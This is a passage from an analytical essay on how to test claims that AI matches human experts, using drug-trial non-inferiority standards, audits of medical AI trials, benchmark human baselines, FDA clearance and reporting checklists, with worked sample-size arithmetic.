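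If the supervisor also changes 3% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, the 92% falls to 89.6%. Editing raises the AI's score as long as the supervisor corrects more answers than they spoil.

In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), GPT-4o and two specialists in weight-loss surgery answered 200 patients' questions. Another specialist, who did not know who had written each answer, corrected any that needed it, and 189 patients then rated the answers. Most patients (64.9%) preferred GPT-4o's answers, and 18.5% preferred the specialists'. Because the answers were checked before patients saw them, the study can't show how patients would fare with GPT-4o's unchecked answers.

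The simplest remedy is to keep the AI's original answers and have people grade those too. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (2026) reports a pilot trial that compared eye doctors writing alone, doctors editing a language model's drafts, and the unedited drafts. Drug researchers can rarely observe the hypothetical case so directly. Grading the original answers works less well for a conversation, because once a supervisor has changed one message, nobody knows what the pupil or patient would have replied to the original.

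*Faculty-supervised AI-supported BOPPPS-CBL and performance on a simulated neurological-emergency assessment* (2026) studied medical interns taught with AI under faculty supervision. It notes that its comparison measures the effect of the whole teaching package, not of the AI's feedback alone. The same limit applies to the supervised tutor in the LearnLM trial.

| What researchers compare with experts working alone | Claim that a good result supports |
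|---|---|
| The AI's unedited answers on every case | The AI alone matches experts |
| The AI's unedited answers on the cases it accepts, with experts scored on the same cases | The AI matches experts on those cases |
| An AI that passes difficult cases to a human | The combined service matches experts |
| AI drafts that an expert checks and edits | Supervised AI matches experts |
| Experts who can consult the AI | Access to the AI does not make experts worse |

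### Experts who use a chatbot, and models that change

When experts in the comparison group copy answers from the AI under test, the measured gap between them and the AI shrinks. If experts are right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, experts who take 30% of their answers from the AI will score 87%, which narrows the gap from ten points to seven. But experts who use a chatbot well, checking what it suggests, may do better than either would alone, which would make the AI look further behind experts working alone than it is.

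The treating physicians in Zeltzer and colleagues' study could see the AI's recommendations by scrolling down, and nobody knows how many did. In the Kenyan trial, a software fault briefly switched on the AI for some control clinicians and caused 45 protocol violations. Agweyu and colleagues expected any remaining contact between the groups to bias the result towards no difference.

Researchers can keep control groups from using AI during study sessions if they plan for it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), the control group could use books and websites but not language models, and a coordinator checked what they opened. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* (2026), a study of students learning English, put its control group in monitored computer rooms. The paper acknowledges that this can't eliminate ordinary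 exposure to AI outside the sessions.

Updating the model during a study can bias the result either way. Suppose experts are right 87% of the time, and an AI is right on 80% of the first 1,000 cases and, after an update, on 90% of the next 1,000. Its average is 85%. If the experts also answered 2,000 cases, the interval for the difference is about −4.1 to +0.1 points, so the AI passes at a five-point margin. But the first version was seven points worse than the experts and the second was three points better, so the average describes neither version. If developers made the update to fix mistakes the study had exposed, the second version's score is also too high.

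Agweyu and colleagues describe their model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients on 22 April. Either the model changed in the first weeks or the label is imprecise. The writing study recorded the model's displayed name and version, turned off its memory and archived every prompt and answer, so a reader could check for a change. Freezing the model or reporting each version separately is better still.

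### Relabelling a failed study

The Kenyan trial also shows the temptation to turn a disappointing superiority study into a parity claim. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Failures occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. (The adjusted result points the opposite way from the raw rates, which is a good reason to fix the method of analysis beforehand.)

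Someone who had seen that interval could choose a margin of 1.10, or borrow the 1.20 margin from the MASAI screening trial, and claim that care with AI is non-inferior.

EMA objects to the late choice of margin and adds that the estimand may be wrong for the new purpose and that the trial may lack assay sensitivity. The Kenyan researchers had removed some visits, and the groups had some contact with each other. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that the clinics' high standards left little room for improvement. All of this could help a claim of parity.

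EMEA's older advice recommended setting a non-inferiority margin in the protocol of any superiority trial if non-inferiority might be a useful result. A team testing whether an AI beats doctors could do the same, as long as it also plans the study to the stricter standard.

Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference in serious events in their trial is not evidence of "safety equivalence", because they had not set a non-inferiority framework in advance. Fourteen patients with AI and 17 without died or were admitted to hospital. The interval for the odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds with AI could be nearly double. Their abstract nevertheless calls the assistance "safe".

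### Several outcomes, several models

Each non-inferiority test has a 2.5% risk of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin. If researchers test ten independent outcomes and claim parity when any one passes, the risk for an AI that is worse by the full margin on all ten is 22%. If they require all ten to pass, the risk does not rise above 2.5%, but a good AI with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all ten only 35% of the time.

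The same arithmetic applies to models. If a team tests six models that are all worse than the experts by the full margin, the chance that at least one passes is up to 14%, and with 20 models it is up to 40%. The true figures are usually somewhat lower, because models compared with the same experts on the same cases tend to pass or fail together.

One remedy is to divide the 2.5% among the tests. With ten tests, each gets 0.25%, and a study that needed 757 cases on each side would need about 1,200. Another is to fix the order of the tests beforehand and stop at the first failure, which does not increase the sample size needed for the first test. EMA requires a procedure of this kind for any conclusions about efficacy or safety, even if researchers draw several of them from the same confidence interval.

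Agweyu and colleagues list eight comparisons of prescribing and of how clinicians handled conditions such as hypertension, without adjusting for the number of tests. The only significant difference was that control clinicians identified more people at risk of diabetes (*p* = 0.023). If AI made no difference to any of the eight and they were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about a third. The improvements in clinical notes, with *p*-values below 0.001, would remain significant after adjustment.

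Picking the best of several models after the test also inflates that model's score through luck, just as picking the best of several lawyers would inflate the lawyer's. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this in their contract study by reporting the average and range for all six newer models. To make a claim about the best model alone, a team should test it again on new cases.

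## How often published studies meet the standards

Drug researchers have had official rules on non-inferiority trials for more than twenty years, so their record is a reasonable baseline for AI research. Rehal and colleagues drew their 168 trials from leading medical journals. Another review, *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024), examined 823 trials published in 2014 and 2019 in journals of every kind. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) followed trials from public registration to publication.

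| | Leading journals, 2010–15 | All journals, 2014 | All journals, 2019 | Registered trials completed 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published trials | 168 | 316 | 507 | 208 |
| State the margin | 98% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Give a reason for its size | 46% | 37% | 57% | 41% |
| Conclude non-inferiority | 79% | 78% | 79% | Not counted |

Almost every team states its margin, and about half explain why they chose it. Rehal and colleagues counted any attempt at an explanation, however weak. Only 17% of the trials they reviewed gave a clinical reason, often a vague one, and 8% based the margin on earlier trials or statistical reviews.

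Few trials set the non-inferiority margin with the fixed-margin method that FDA recommends. Althunian, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, found that researchers explained the margin in 115 of 273 trials, based it on the comparator's past results in 47, and used the fixed-margin method in only 13. Five teams derived the margin from earlier results for the new drug, which don't show how much of the old drug's effect patients might lose. Sengul and colleagues found that even in 2019, only 5% of trials reported how much of the comparator's effect the margin would preserve.

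### Margins that nobody can check

The easiest way for researchers to prove that they chose their margin before seeing the data is to enter it in a public register. Of the 266 older trials that Reinaud and colleagues found on ClinicalTrials.gov, eight (3.0%) had a margin listed at registration. Another 20 had one added after data collection on the main outcome had finished, and 227 never had one listed there. Of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, 9.2% had a margin listed at registration.

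By contrast, Sengul and colleagues found that 94.5% of the 2019 trials fixed their margin before they assigned patients to groups, according to the trials' own papers and protocols. Most of those accounts are probably true. Reinaud and colleagues could compare the margin registered at the start with the published one in five trials, and the two matched in all five. But researchers who planned to adjust their margin would be unlikely to register it first, so these matches are weak evidence about the other trials. An earlier study cited by Reinaud and colleagues compared published margins with those in protocols sent to ethics committees and found that 9% differed.

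Authors can also state a margin and then misapply it. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* describes a 2021 trial in which Bennett and colleagues compared bisoprolol, a heart drug, with placebo. The margin came to −1.38 and the interval ran from −1.67 to +2.49. Because the interval extended below the margin, the trial failed to show that the drug was non-inferior, but Bennett and colleagues concluded that it was. The reviewers think the published interval may contain a typing error. A graph of the interval against the margin would have made the problem obvious, but fewer than a quarter of the studies they reviewed included one.

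Direct evidence of assay sensitivity is even rarer. Only about 2% of the trials in each of Reinaud and colleagues' two groups had a control group with no active treatment. In nearly all the others, readers have to assume, or infer from older trials, that the comparator worked in the new trial.

### Imaging studies up to 2019

The audits of AI studies mostly concern more basic matters than the margin, such as whether researchers tested the AI on new patients. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, searched for studies published up to June 2019 that compared expert clinicians with deep learning, the kind of AI that learns to recognise patterns from raw images. They found 81 non-randomised studies:

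- Nine were prospective, which means that the researchers collected new cases instead of reusing old ones, and six of those nine took place in a real clinic.
- The reviewers judged 58 to be at high risk of bias.
- The median number of experts in the comparison was four.
- In 61 abstracts, the authors described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians.

Four experts are too few to support a claim about a whole profession, however many scans they read.

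The 81 studies were also better than the field as a whole in one respect, because Nagendran and colleagues had already rejected 34 papers for problems with the human comparison, such as the experts having helped to set the correct answers.

Few authors qualified their claims. In 23 abstracts, authors called the AI superior to clinicians without mentioning a need for further prospective trials. In seven papers, authors wrote that doctors could start using the program, although only two of the seven programs had been tested prospectively in a real clinic.

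In an early randomised trial, researchers in China assigned 350 children at eye clinics to have either an AI platform or a senior consultant assess them for cataracts. The AI had diagnosed 98% of cases correctly in an earlier non-randomised study, but in the trial it was right 87% of the time, compared with 99% for the consultants. The drop could have several causes, but someone who read only the earlier study would have thought the AI nearly matched the consultants.

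In a second trial, doctors used a program that points out polyps during colonoscopy, and they knew whether it was running. The same researchers then began another trial that uses a sham AI system to hide this from the doctors, which shows that blinding is possible even for tools that doctors use live.

All of these programs are now obsolete, so the audit doesn't show how well today's AI reads scans. It is still useful as a record of how freely researchers claimed that AI matched experts after testing it on old images against only four of them.

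### Randomised trials of AI in medicine

Randomised trials became much more common after 2019. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 published between 2018 and November 2023. In 81 of them, the researchers set out to show that AI improved care, and the other five had a non-inferiority design.

The 86 trials are mostly about assistance. In 58, clinicians who used AI were compared with clinicians who did not, and in another 20, AI was compared with routine care. Only eight put an AI working alone against clinicians:

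| Result, AI alone against clinicians | Trials |
|---|---|
| AI significantly better | 3 |
| AI non-inferior | 3 |
| No significant difference | 1 |
| AI significantly worse | 1 |

All five non-inferiority trials succeeded, counting the three in the table and two in which clinicians used AI. That is not unusual, because about 79% of ordinary non-inferiority trials succeed, and at that rate five in a row would succeed almost a third of the time. Journals may also have been less willing to publish failures, a risk that Han and colleagues raise about the whole set of 86. Han and colleagues did not record how wide the margins were, how researchers chose them or who was blinded, so readers can't tell whether the five trials found close matches or succeeded because their margins were generous.

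Most of the 86 trials would have been too small to show parity. The median trial analysed 359 patients. If half were in each group and the AI and the clinicians both succeeded 90% of the time, a trial of that size would have about a one-in-three chance of showing non-inferiority at a five-point margin.

Published studies meet standards for reporting better than standards for design. CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting randomised trials of AI, appeared in September 2020. Among 65 randomised trials published afterwards, the median trial covered 90% of the checklist's items, although only ten teams mentioned using it. However, only 20% of the trials identified the version of the algorithm, so readers of the others can't tell whether the program on sale is the one tested.

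The same 65 trials did badly on blinding and on assay sensitivity. Nobody was blinded in 24 trials, one party was in 21, and both were in two. The other 18 gave no details about blinding. All but one of the trials had two groups, and the exception compared two chatbots with a control group, so none had the three groups needed to compare an AI with both an established option and minimal help.

In a more recent review, *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026) analysed 84 trials of AI-based apps and devices that patients use themselves, most of them for metabolic, musculoskeletal or mental health conditions. They found that 64.3% were open-label, meaning everyone knew which treatment each patient received. Another 13.1% had some blinding, and for 22.6% the researchers did not report whether there was any. In 39.3% of the trials,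 the researchers reported no calculation of how many patients they needed. These figures may understate the problem, because the review excluded 12 studies, mainly for poor quality or missing data.

Zah and colleagues attribute the lack of blinding to the tools, since patients have to learn to use them before the trial begins. That justifies not blinding patients, but outcome assessors can still be blinded unless patients report their own results. About half of the ordinary non-inferiority trials in Reinaud and colleagues' samples were also open-label, so blinding is poor in ordinary trials and somewhat worse in AI trials.

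These trials mostly compared the tool with standard care or a waiting list, which can't show that an app matches a therapist or dietitian.

### Studies of language models

Language models are much easier to test than medical devices, because anyone with an account can paste in exam questions. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, more than three a day. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. The other 1,048 used real patients' data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

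According to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, Bedi and colleagues found in an earlier count that only 5% of 519 studies used real data from patient care, compared with 23% in the larger review. The difference may reflect improvement or a looser definition of real data.

At least a quarter of the studies in Chen and colleagues' review had samples smaller than 30. If an AI and a group of doctors each answer 30 cases and both are right about 90% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is plus or minus about 15 percentage points. Models outperformed humans in 33% of the review's 1,046 head-to-head comparisons. The other two-thirds include both ties and losses, so this figure doesn't show how often models matched humans. The results depended heavily on how realistic the tasks were and how well trained the humans were.

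The largest audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), covers law, education, coding and science as well as medicine. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks. They examined which AI the researchers had tested and how the researchers described it, but not the human side of the comparison.

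Gringras and Salahshoor found that in about 52.5% of abstracts, researchers stated their conclusion in terms of AI in general, not the model they had tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave the date of the test. Some models can either reason at length before they answer or reply at once, and researchers stated which setting they had used in only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models.

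These omissions matter most for claims that AI falls short of experts. Suppose a hospital team tests a small, cheap model without web access or extended reasoning, finds that it trails junior doctors, and concludes that "AI cannot diagnose". The result applies only to that model in that setting. A comparison needs to specify which AI was tested for the same reason it needs to specify which experts were.

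Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time, using an index from Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5, and they estimate that it grows by about four points a year. But this figure depends on estimated test dates for most of the papers. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The size of the lag is therefore uncertain, since researchers who record the date may also choose better models, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the lag.

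An AI model extracted the information from the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 150 against other AI models rather than a large panel of human readers. They estimate that their search caught about 60% of the relevant papers. Journals' standards seem to affect how much studies report. Ko and colleagues, whose audit *Frontier Lag* cites, examined 159 papers in top medical journals and found that 96.9% gave the model's version, 50.9% the date of the test and 49.1% the exact prompt.

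The Stanford review of research on AI in schools comes close to an audit, but it sorted papers by whether they could show cause and effect, not by whether they compared AI fairly with human tutors. Neither that review nor *Frontier Lag* reports how many studies of tutoring or legal work set a margin, blinded their graders or recruited suitable experts.

### Benchmarks and their missing humans

AI developers often claim parity on the strength of a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a published human score. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked where such scores come from. They reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks on which models answer questions about images, and looked for the human comparison:

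- In 52 of the papers, the authors reported no human score at all.
- In another 28, they gave a score without the number of people who took the test.
- In one, they stated a time limit for the human participants.
- In one, they stated the resolution of the screen.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether such details matter. They showed online participants 960 images with questions from ten of the benchmarks. The four conditions varied whether people saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and whether they read the question before or after the image. People got 66.9% right in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat people's score in the hardest condition and six beat their score in the easiest.

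Published human scores can also differ considerably from those Kang and colleagues measured. The largest difference was on V\*, a benchmark that tests the ability to spot small details in large images. The published human score is 98.95%, but people in Kang and colleagues' experiment averaged 60.6% at best. A model that scored 80% would be about 19 points below the published score and 19 points above the measured one. Neither human score is simply wrong, because the test conditions differed. Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions, offered two answers instead of the original choices, and showed images at a fixed size without a zoom, so some details may have been too small to see. A developer who wants to claim parity with people on V\* has to decide whether to let people zoom in.

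*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines three years of language-technology papers in which people judged long pieces of generated text. It checks each paper for 20 basic facts that another team would need to repeat the evaluation, and finds that authors often leave some of them out. Researchers increasingly use such judgements to decide whether an AI can replace human graders, but the AI's agreement with them is hard to interpret if they are poorly documented.

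### Cleared by the regulator

Most medical AI products on the US market have not had to pass a comparison with doctors. The FDA clears nearly all of them through its 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports that 97.1% of 1,016 authorised devices took this route, and that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2%.

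Substantial equivalence differs from a parity claim in two ways:

1. The comparator is another device. A program that marks suspicious areas on X-rays can be substantially equivalent to an older program that does the same, even if neither reads X-rays as well as a radiologist.
2. The word "equivalence" doesn't have its statistical meaning here. Clearance does not imply that anyone has ruled out a difference larger than some margin in either direction.

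A company can include a study of radiologists in its application, and some do more than the route requires. But "FDA-cleared" alone is not evidence that a product matches clinicians. The older device it was compared with may have been cleared by comparison with an even older one, so quality can decline over successive comparisons, as it can in a chain of non-inferiority trials, although researchers in those trials at least test each new drug against a stated margin.

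In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Stage reached | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
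| Main outcome was patients' health, such as survival or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

These figures are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in FDA's device summaries, so they could have missed trials that independent researchers ran later. They also point out that FDA holds unpublished safety information. Still, most devices would have a trial only if the search had missed about 19 trials for every one it found.

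Evidence below the level of a formal trial is more common. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of applications for these devices included an analysis of existing patient data and 8.6% included a formal clinical trial. In the other 22.8%, companies reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device. An analysis of existing data can be a sound basis for a claim about accuracy if it includes a fair comparison with clinicians, but the percentages don't show how many of these analyses did.

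### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what authors must report. Several apply to AI, and each covers one kind of study. The four most relevant to claims about experts are CONSORT-AI for randomised trials, STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI for early clinical tests of systems that support decisions, and TRIPOD-LLM for prediction models that use large language models.

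CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 37 in the main CONSORT checklist. They cover the AI itself, such as its version, the data it receives, how people work with it and what mistakes it makes, but none covers the margin. The main checklist covers blinding, and the separate extension for non-inferiority trials covers margins. Under that extension, authors should state the margin, preferably justify it on clinical grounds, and explain how it relates to the comparator's effect in earlier trials. A team running a non-inferiority trial of an AI therefore needs all three documents, and a journal that enforces only CONSORT-AI could publish the trial without any justification for its margin.

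STARD-AI suits many diagnostic studies, but it was not designed for claims that AI matches experts, because a study of diagnostic accuracy doesn't have to include any clinicians. The original STARD checklist includes an item on whether the people who read the test already knew the result of the reference standard. This blinding is useful, but it doesn't hide from graders whether a person or a machine did the work.

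TRIPOD-LLM is the most detailed of the four on language models, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that it still leaves out much of what determines how a model performs when it is tested, and that none of the four fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers ask a commercial chatbot questions and score its answers. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers details such as the exact model, date, reasoning setting and available tools.

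*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, calls for more detail about human comparisons. Developers should disclose how many people took part, how they recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. If there was no human comparison, they should explain why and justify whatever they used instead. The same disclosures would suit a report on a legal or tutoring product.

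Any of these checklists improves what readers learn about a study, but a weak comparison can still satisfy every item. A trial with three tired experts, a 20-point margin and graders who can see the labels would meet a reporting guideline if its authors disclosed all of this. At most, a checklist makes such a study easy to reject.

### Eight studies against the rules

None of the audits above scores AI studies on margin, comparator, assay sensitivity and blinding together, so they can't show what share meets the full standard. Figures for single criteria can still give an upper limit. Among the 2019 drug trials in Sengul and colleagues' review, 57% gave a reason for the margin and 37% were double-blind or probably so. At most 37% did both, and the true share is probably lower. The same calculation isn't possible for AI studies, because nobody has counted how many justify a margin.

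Some AI researchers do set a margin for how much worse an AI may perform than a human expert. *SIFTING* (2026) replaces one randomly chosen human reader with a program that stages lung tumours from written reports, and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than 0.5%. With three readers and agreement averaged over pairs, the program could agree with the other two up to 0.75% less than the replaced reader did and still pass. That is strict compared with the ten-point margins typical of drug trials measured in percentage points, but the choice of margin still needs to be justified.

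The table below shows how eight well-documented studies from medicine, education and law score on all four standards and on the analysis. "Not needed" means the rule doesn't apply, usually because the claim is that the AI was better. The studies were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often studies in the field meet the standards, and a different selection would have produced better or worse scores.

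| Study | Margin | Comparator | Assay sensitivity | Blinding | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI breast screening, AI-supported reading | Partly: workload helped to set it | Yes: two radiologists, as usual | Partly: no single-reader group | Partly: radiologists knew, but the outcome was a later diagnosis | Yes: whole interval inside the margin |
| ScreenTrustCAD, radiologist plus AI | Partly: larger than what a second reader adds | Yes: two radiologists, as usual | Partly: no check that one reader would fail | Partly: separate first readings, then a shared discussion | Yes: same women, interval against the margin |
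| AMIE in a Boston clinic | No: none set | Partly: clinicians could read AMIE's output | No: no weaker group, and only 98 patients | Mostly: graders guessed the source 59% of the time | No: "no significant difference" read as similarity |
| K Health's urgent care AI | Not needed: AI scored higher | Partly: physicians could see the AI's advice | Not needed: it found a ten-point gap | No: graders knew the source | No: left out visits where the AI was unsure |
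| LearnLM under a teacher's supervision | No: none set | Yes: experienced tutors on the same chat system | Partly: tutors clearly beat hints only on the current topic | Yes: students saw the same screen | Partly: little allowance for repeat sessions |
| AI-written surgical cases for trainees | Partly: half a mark, not validated | Yes: clinicians' cases from real patients | No: no group without cases | Partly: everyone took the same test | Yes: reported the result as unresolved |
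| Vals AI's legal research test | Not needed: AI scored higher | Partly: one firm, number of lawyers not given | Unclear: no novices, and a small lead | Yes: graders did not know the source | No: no confidence intervals |
| Arbel and Hoffman's hidden contract clauses | Not needed: AI far ahead | Partly: lawyers barely beat the public | Yes: it found a gap of 29 points | Not needed: the signed clause gives the answer | Partly: only three disputes with human answers |

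No study has a plain "yes" in every column that applies to it. The two breast-screening trials come closest, and they also needed by far the most participants. None of the three studies that set a margin based it only on what a worse result would mean for the people affected.

The studies that found AI clearly ahead do not have to separately satisfy two of the hardest rules, because a large lead makes a margin unnecessary and shows that the study could detect a difference. Their conclusions depend on a fair comparator and fair grading.

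Some of these verdicts are debatable. An assessor following the FDA would let the saving in radiologists' time count towards MASAI's margin, but one following the EMA would not. An assessor might also mark down LearnLM's comparator because the human tutors worked by text chat, which may not be how they teach best. Two people scoring the eight studies independently would probably disagree on several cells, and a full audit would need to measure how often.

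## Whether drug-trial standards suit AI

Since even careful AI studies miss some of the rules, the fault may lie with the rules, which regulators wrote for drugs. The argument for applying them to AI runs as follows:

1. People act on parity claims. A school that believes an AI tutor matches its human tutors may let them go, and if the claim is false, its pupils lose part of a service that worked.
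2. The statistical error is the same whatever researchers compare. A small sample or careless grading hides a shortfall in contract review as easily as in a drug.
3. No cheaper design controls that error.
4. Anyone who claims that an AI matches experts should therefore meet the standards of a non-inferiority trial.

The statistical premise is the hardest to dispute, because the formulas are not specific to drugs. Only some of the conventions, such as the 2.5% error rate, come from medicine. A school that could rehire its tutors after a bad term might accept a 10% error rate. With a five-point margin and success rates of 90%, that would reduce the number of cases needed on each side from 757 to 473.

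The premise about consequences holds only where somebody would use the result to replace experts. If a law firm adds an AI to check its lawyers' contracts, it replaces no lawyers and mainly needs to know whether the checks help. The premise about cost is too strong, because some cheaper designs also control the error. These designs drop random assignment or years of follow-up, but they keep the margin, the competent comparator and the check that the study could detect a shortfall.

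### Models change faster than trials

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, appeared on 1 September. Ten weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor. The MASAI researchers had to wait up to two years after each screening to count interval cancers. By the time a trial on that schedule reported its results, the system it tested would no longer be in use. Gringras and Salahshoor also found that many studies start with a model that is already behind the best available.

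An old result keeps some of its value, but how much depends on whether the model matched the experts. If it did, its successor probably will too, unless the developer has made the new model smaller and cheaper. If it fell short, readers learn little about its successor. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Claude went within a year from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to comfortably beating them.

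Much of the work can also be reused when a new model is released, because the margin, the cases, the answer key and the experts' answers stay the same. Those are usually the expensive parts.

### No agreed placebo or margin in law or teaching

Cardiologists can base a non-inferiority margin on decades of placebo-controlled trials. Nobody has run such trials of contract review, so any margin a legal AI company picks will look arbitrary.

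The legal profession has not agreed on a margin, which is a good reason to distrust claims that AI matches lawyers. Those claims should still follow the rules, because "matches" has no definite meaning without a margin. Researchers can set their own margin in advance without waiting for the profession to agree, and publish the whole interval so that each reader can apply a different one. If the interval runs from −4 to +3 points, a firm that would tolerate a five-point loss can accept the AI, but a firm that would tolerate only three can't.

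Clients and teachers could also help to set the margin. Schumi and Wittes warn that drug regulators may want more than doctors' or patients' opinions, such as evidence about the size and variability of the effect. Law and teaching have no regulator who approves margins, so even a documented survey of clients would be an improvement.

### People who have no expert

Most tenants who receive an eviction notice don't have a lawyer, and most pupils don't have a tutor. For them, the fair comparison is with what they would do without the AI. This is a sound argument about the choice of comparator, and using that comparison also makes the study much cheaper.

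Suppose that 40% of tenants respond correctly on their own, 60% do with an AI, and 75% would with a lawyer. Researchers would need about 127 tenants in each group for a 90% chance of showing that the AI is better than no help, and they would not have to set a margin. To show that an AI matches lawyers within a margin of five points, they would need about 2,000 in each group if both succeeded 60% of the time.

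In this example the AI is well worth having, though it is much worse than a lawyer. To show that it helps, researchers have to include a group without the AI, partly because people without it usually turn to a leaflet, a friend or a free chatbot, and partly because confident wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice.

The argument from access supports offering the AI to people who have no expert. It does not justify a council closing its legal advice office because an AI is available, since the people who used that office had an expert.

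### Rare, grave errors

Average accuracy counts a doctor's missed heart attack the same as a tutor's wrong sum, so an AI can pass on average accuracy and still be dangerous. Even if an AI makes no grave errors in 757 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of such errors extends to about one in 200. If experts make a grave error once in 1,000 cases and the AI makes three, researchers would need about 10,500 cases in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

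Average results can hide serious harms in drug trials too, so regulators look at side effects separately. A non-inferiority result on average accuracy is likewise not enough to show that AI matches human experts, but a looser standard would miss grave errors just as easily.

Researchers can reduce the number of cases needed by deliberately selecting those where a grave error is possible. If one routine case in 50 is of this kind, the error rates in the example become 5% for the experts and 15% for the AI on those cases, and about 184 of them on each side would be enough. However, researchers can select only for dangers they have thought of.

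### When AI is plainly better

AI now leads by so much on many tests that researchers can show superiority directly, as Arbel and Hoffman did with hidden contract clauses. Such studies need neither a non-inferiority margin nor separate evidence of assay sensitivity, so the objection is right about them.

Developers still have little reason to skip the non-inferiority margin, though. If an AI is right 95% of the time and experts 90%, a study needs about 580 cases per group for a 90% chance of showing that the AI is better, but only about 145 per group for the same chance of showing that it is non-inferior with a margin of five percentage points. A team that registers a margin can therefore fall back on a non-inferiority claim if the AI's lead turns out to be small.

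### Testing AI with people instead of against them

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to testing AI alone against humans alone. They argue that benchmarks steer AI development, so such tests push developers towards replacing workers. The tests also ignore skills that matter in joint work, such as asking clarifying questions and admitting uncertainty. The paper cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI could make a human-AI team perform worse, because people found the AI harder to predict.

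Kulveit and colleagues expect the objection that studies with people are slow and expensive. They propose three tiers: cheap tests of the AI alone for screening, tests with simulated users while developers refine the design, and tests with real people before deployment. They admit that simulated users probably understate people's tiredness, biases and variety. They keep the tests of the AI alone because they think these address a different question.

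The objection changes what researchers should compare, but not how they can show that one option is no worse than another. MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD tested radiologists working with AI, and both needed a margin. Experts can also do worse with AI than alone. Kulveit and colleagues describe research by Chen and Chan in which a language model that gave feedback on people's drafts helped non-experts come closer to experts, but one that did the writing made experts' work worse. A firm that gives its experts an AI should therefore want evidence that they do no worse with it.

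### Cheaper designs that keep the margin

Evaluators can keep up with new models by fixing the cases, the experts' answers, the marking and the margin once, then rerunning the same protocol on every version. Reruns can be quick. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI for biological risks, describes getting access to an OpenAI model on 26 October, sending first findings four days later and delivering a final report on 13 November, before the public release on the 17th. OpenAI changed the model during those weeks, supplying an updated variant after SecureBio reported that a variant without the usual filters rarely refused dangerous requests.

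Once a test protocol is frozen, it has to stay unchanged, including the software that runs the test. Anthropic reruns the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, on each new model, and it recently updated the software that runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old version and 0.55 under the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. These changes reversed the order of the two models and could decide a test with a five-point margin, though Anthropic considers them unimportant for its purposes.

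Reusing stored answers also carries over any chance error in the original panel's scores. If the experts happened to score three points below their profession's average, every later model is compared with a baseline three points too low. Developers may also train their models for the test, although keeping the questions unpublished helps to prevent this.

Testing the AI and the experts on the same cases reduces the sample size more. Suppose both are right 90% of the time and half of each side's mistakes are on cases the other also gets wrong. A study with a five-point margin then needs about 420 shared cases, instead of 757 separate cases for each side. The reduction shrinks as the overlap falls and disappears if the two make their mistakes independently. The design suits reading scans and reviewing contracts but not tutoring, because a pupil who has learned fractions from a human tutor can't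 learn them afresh from an AI.

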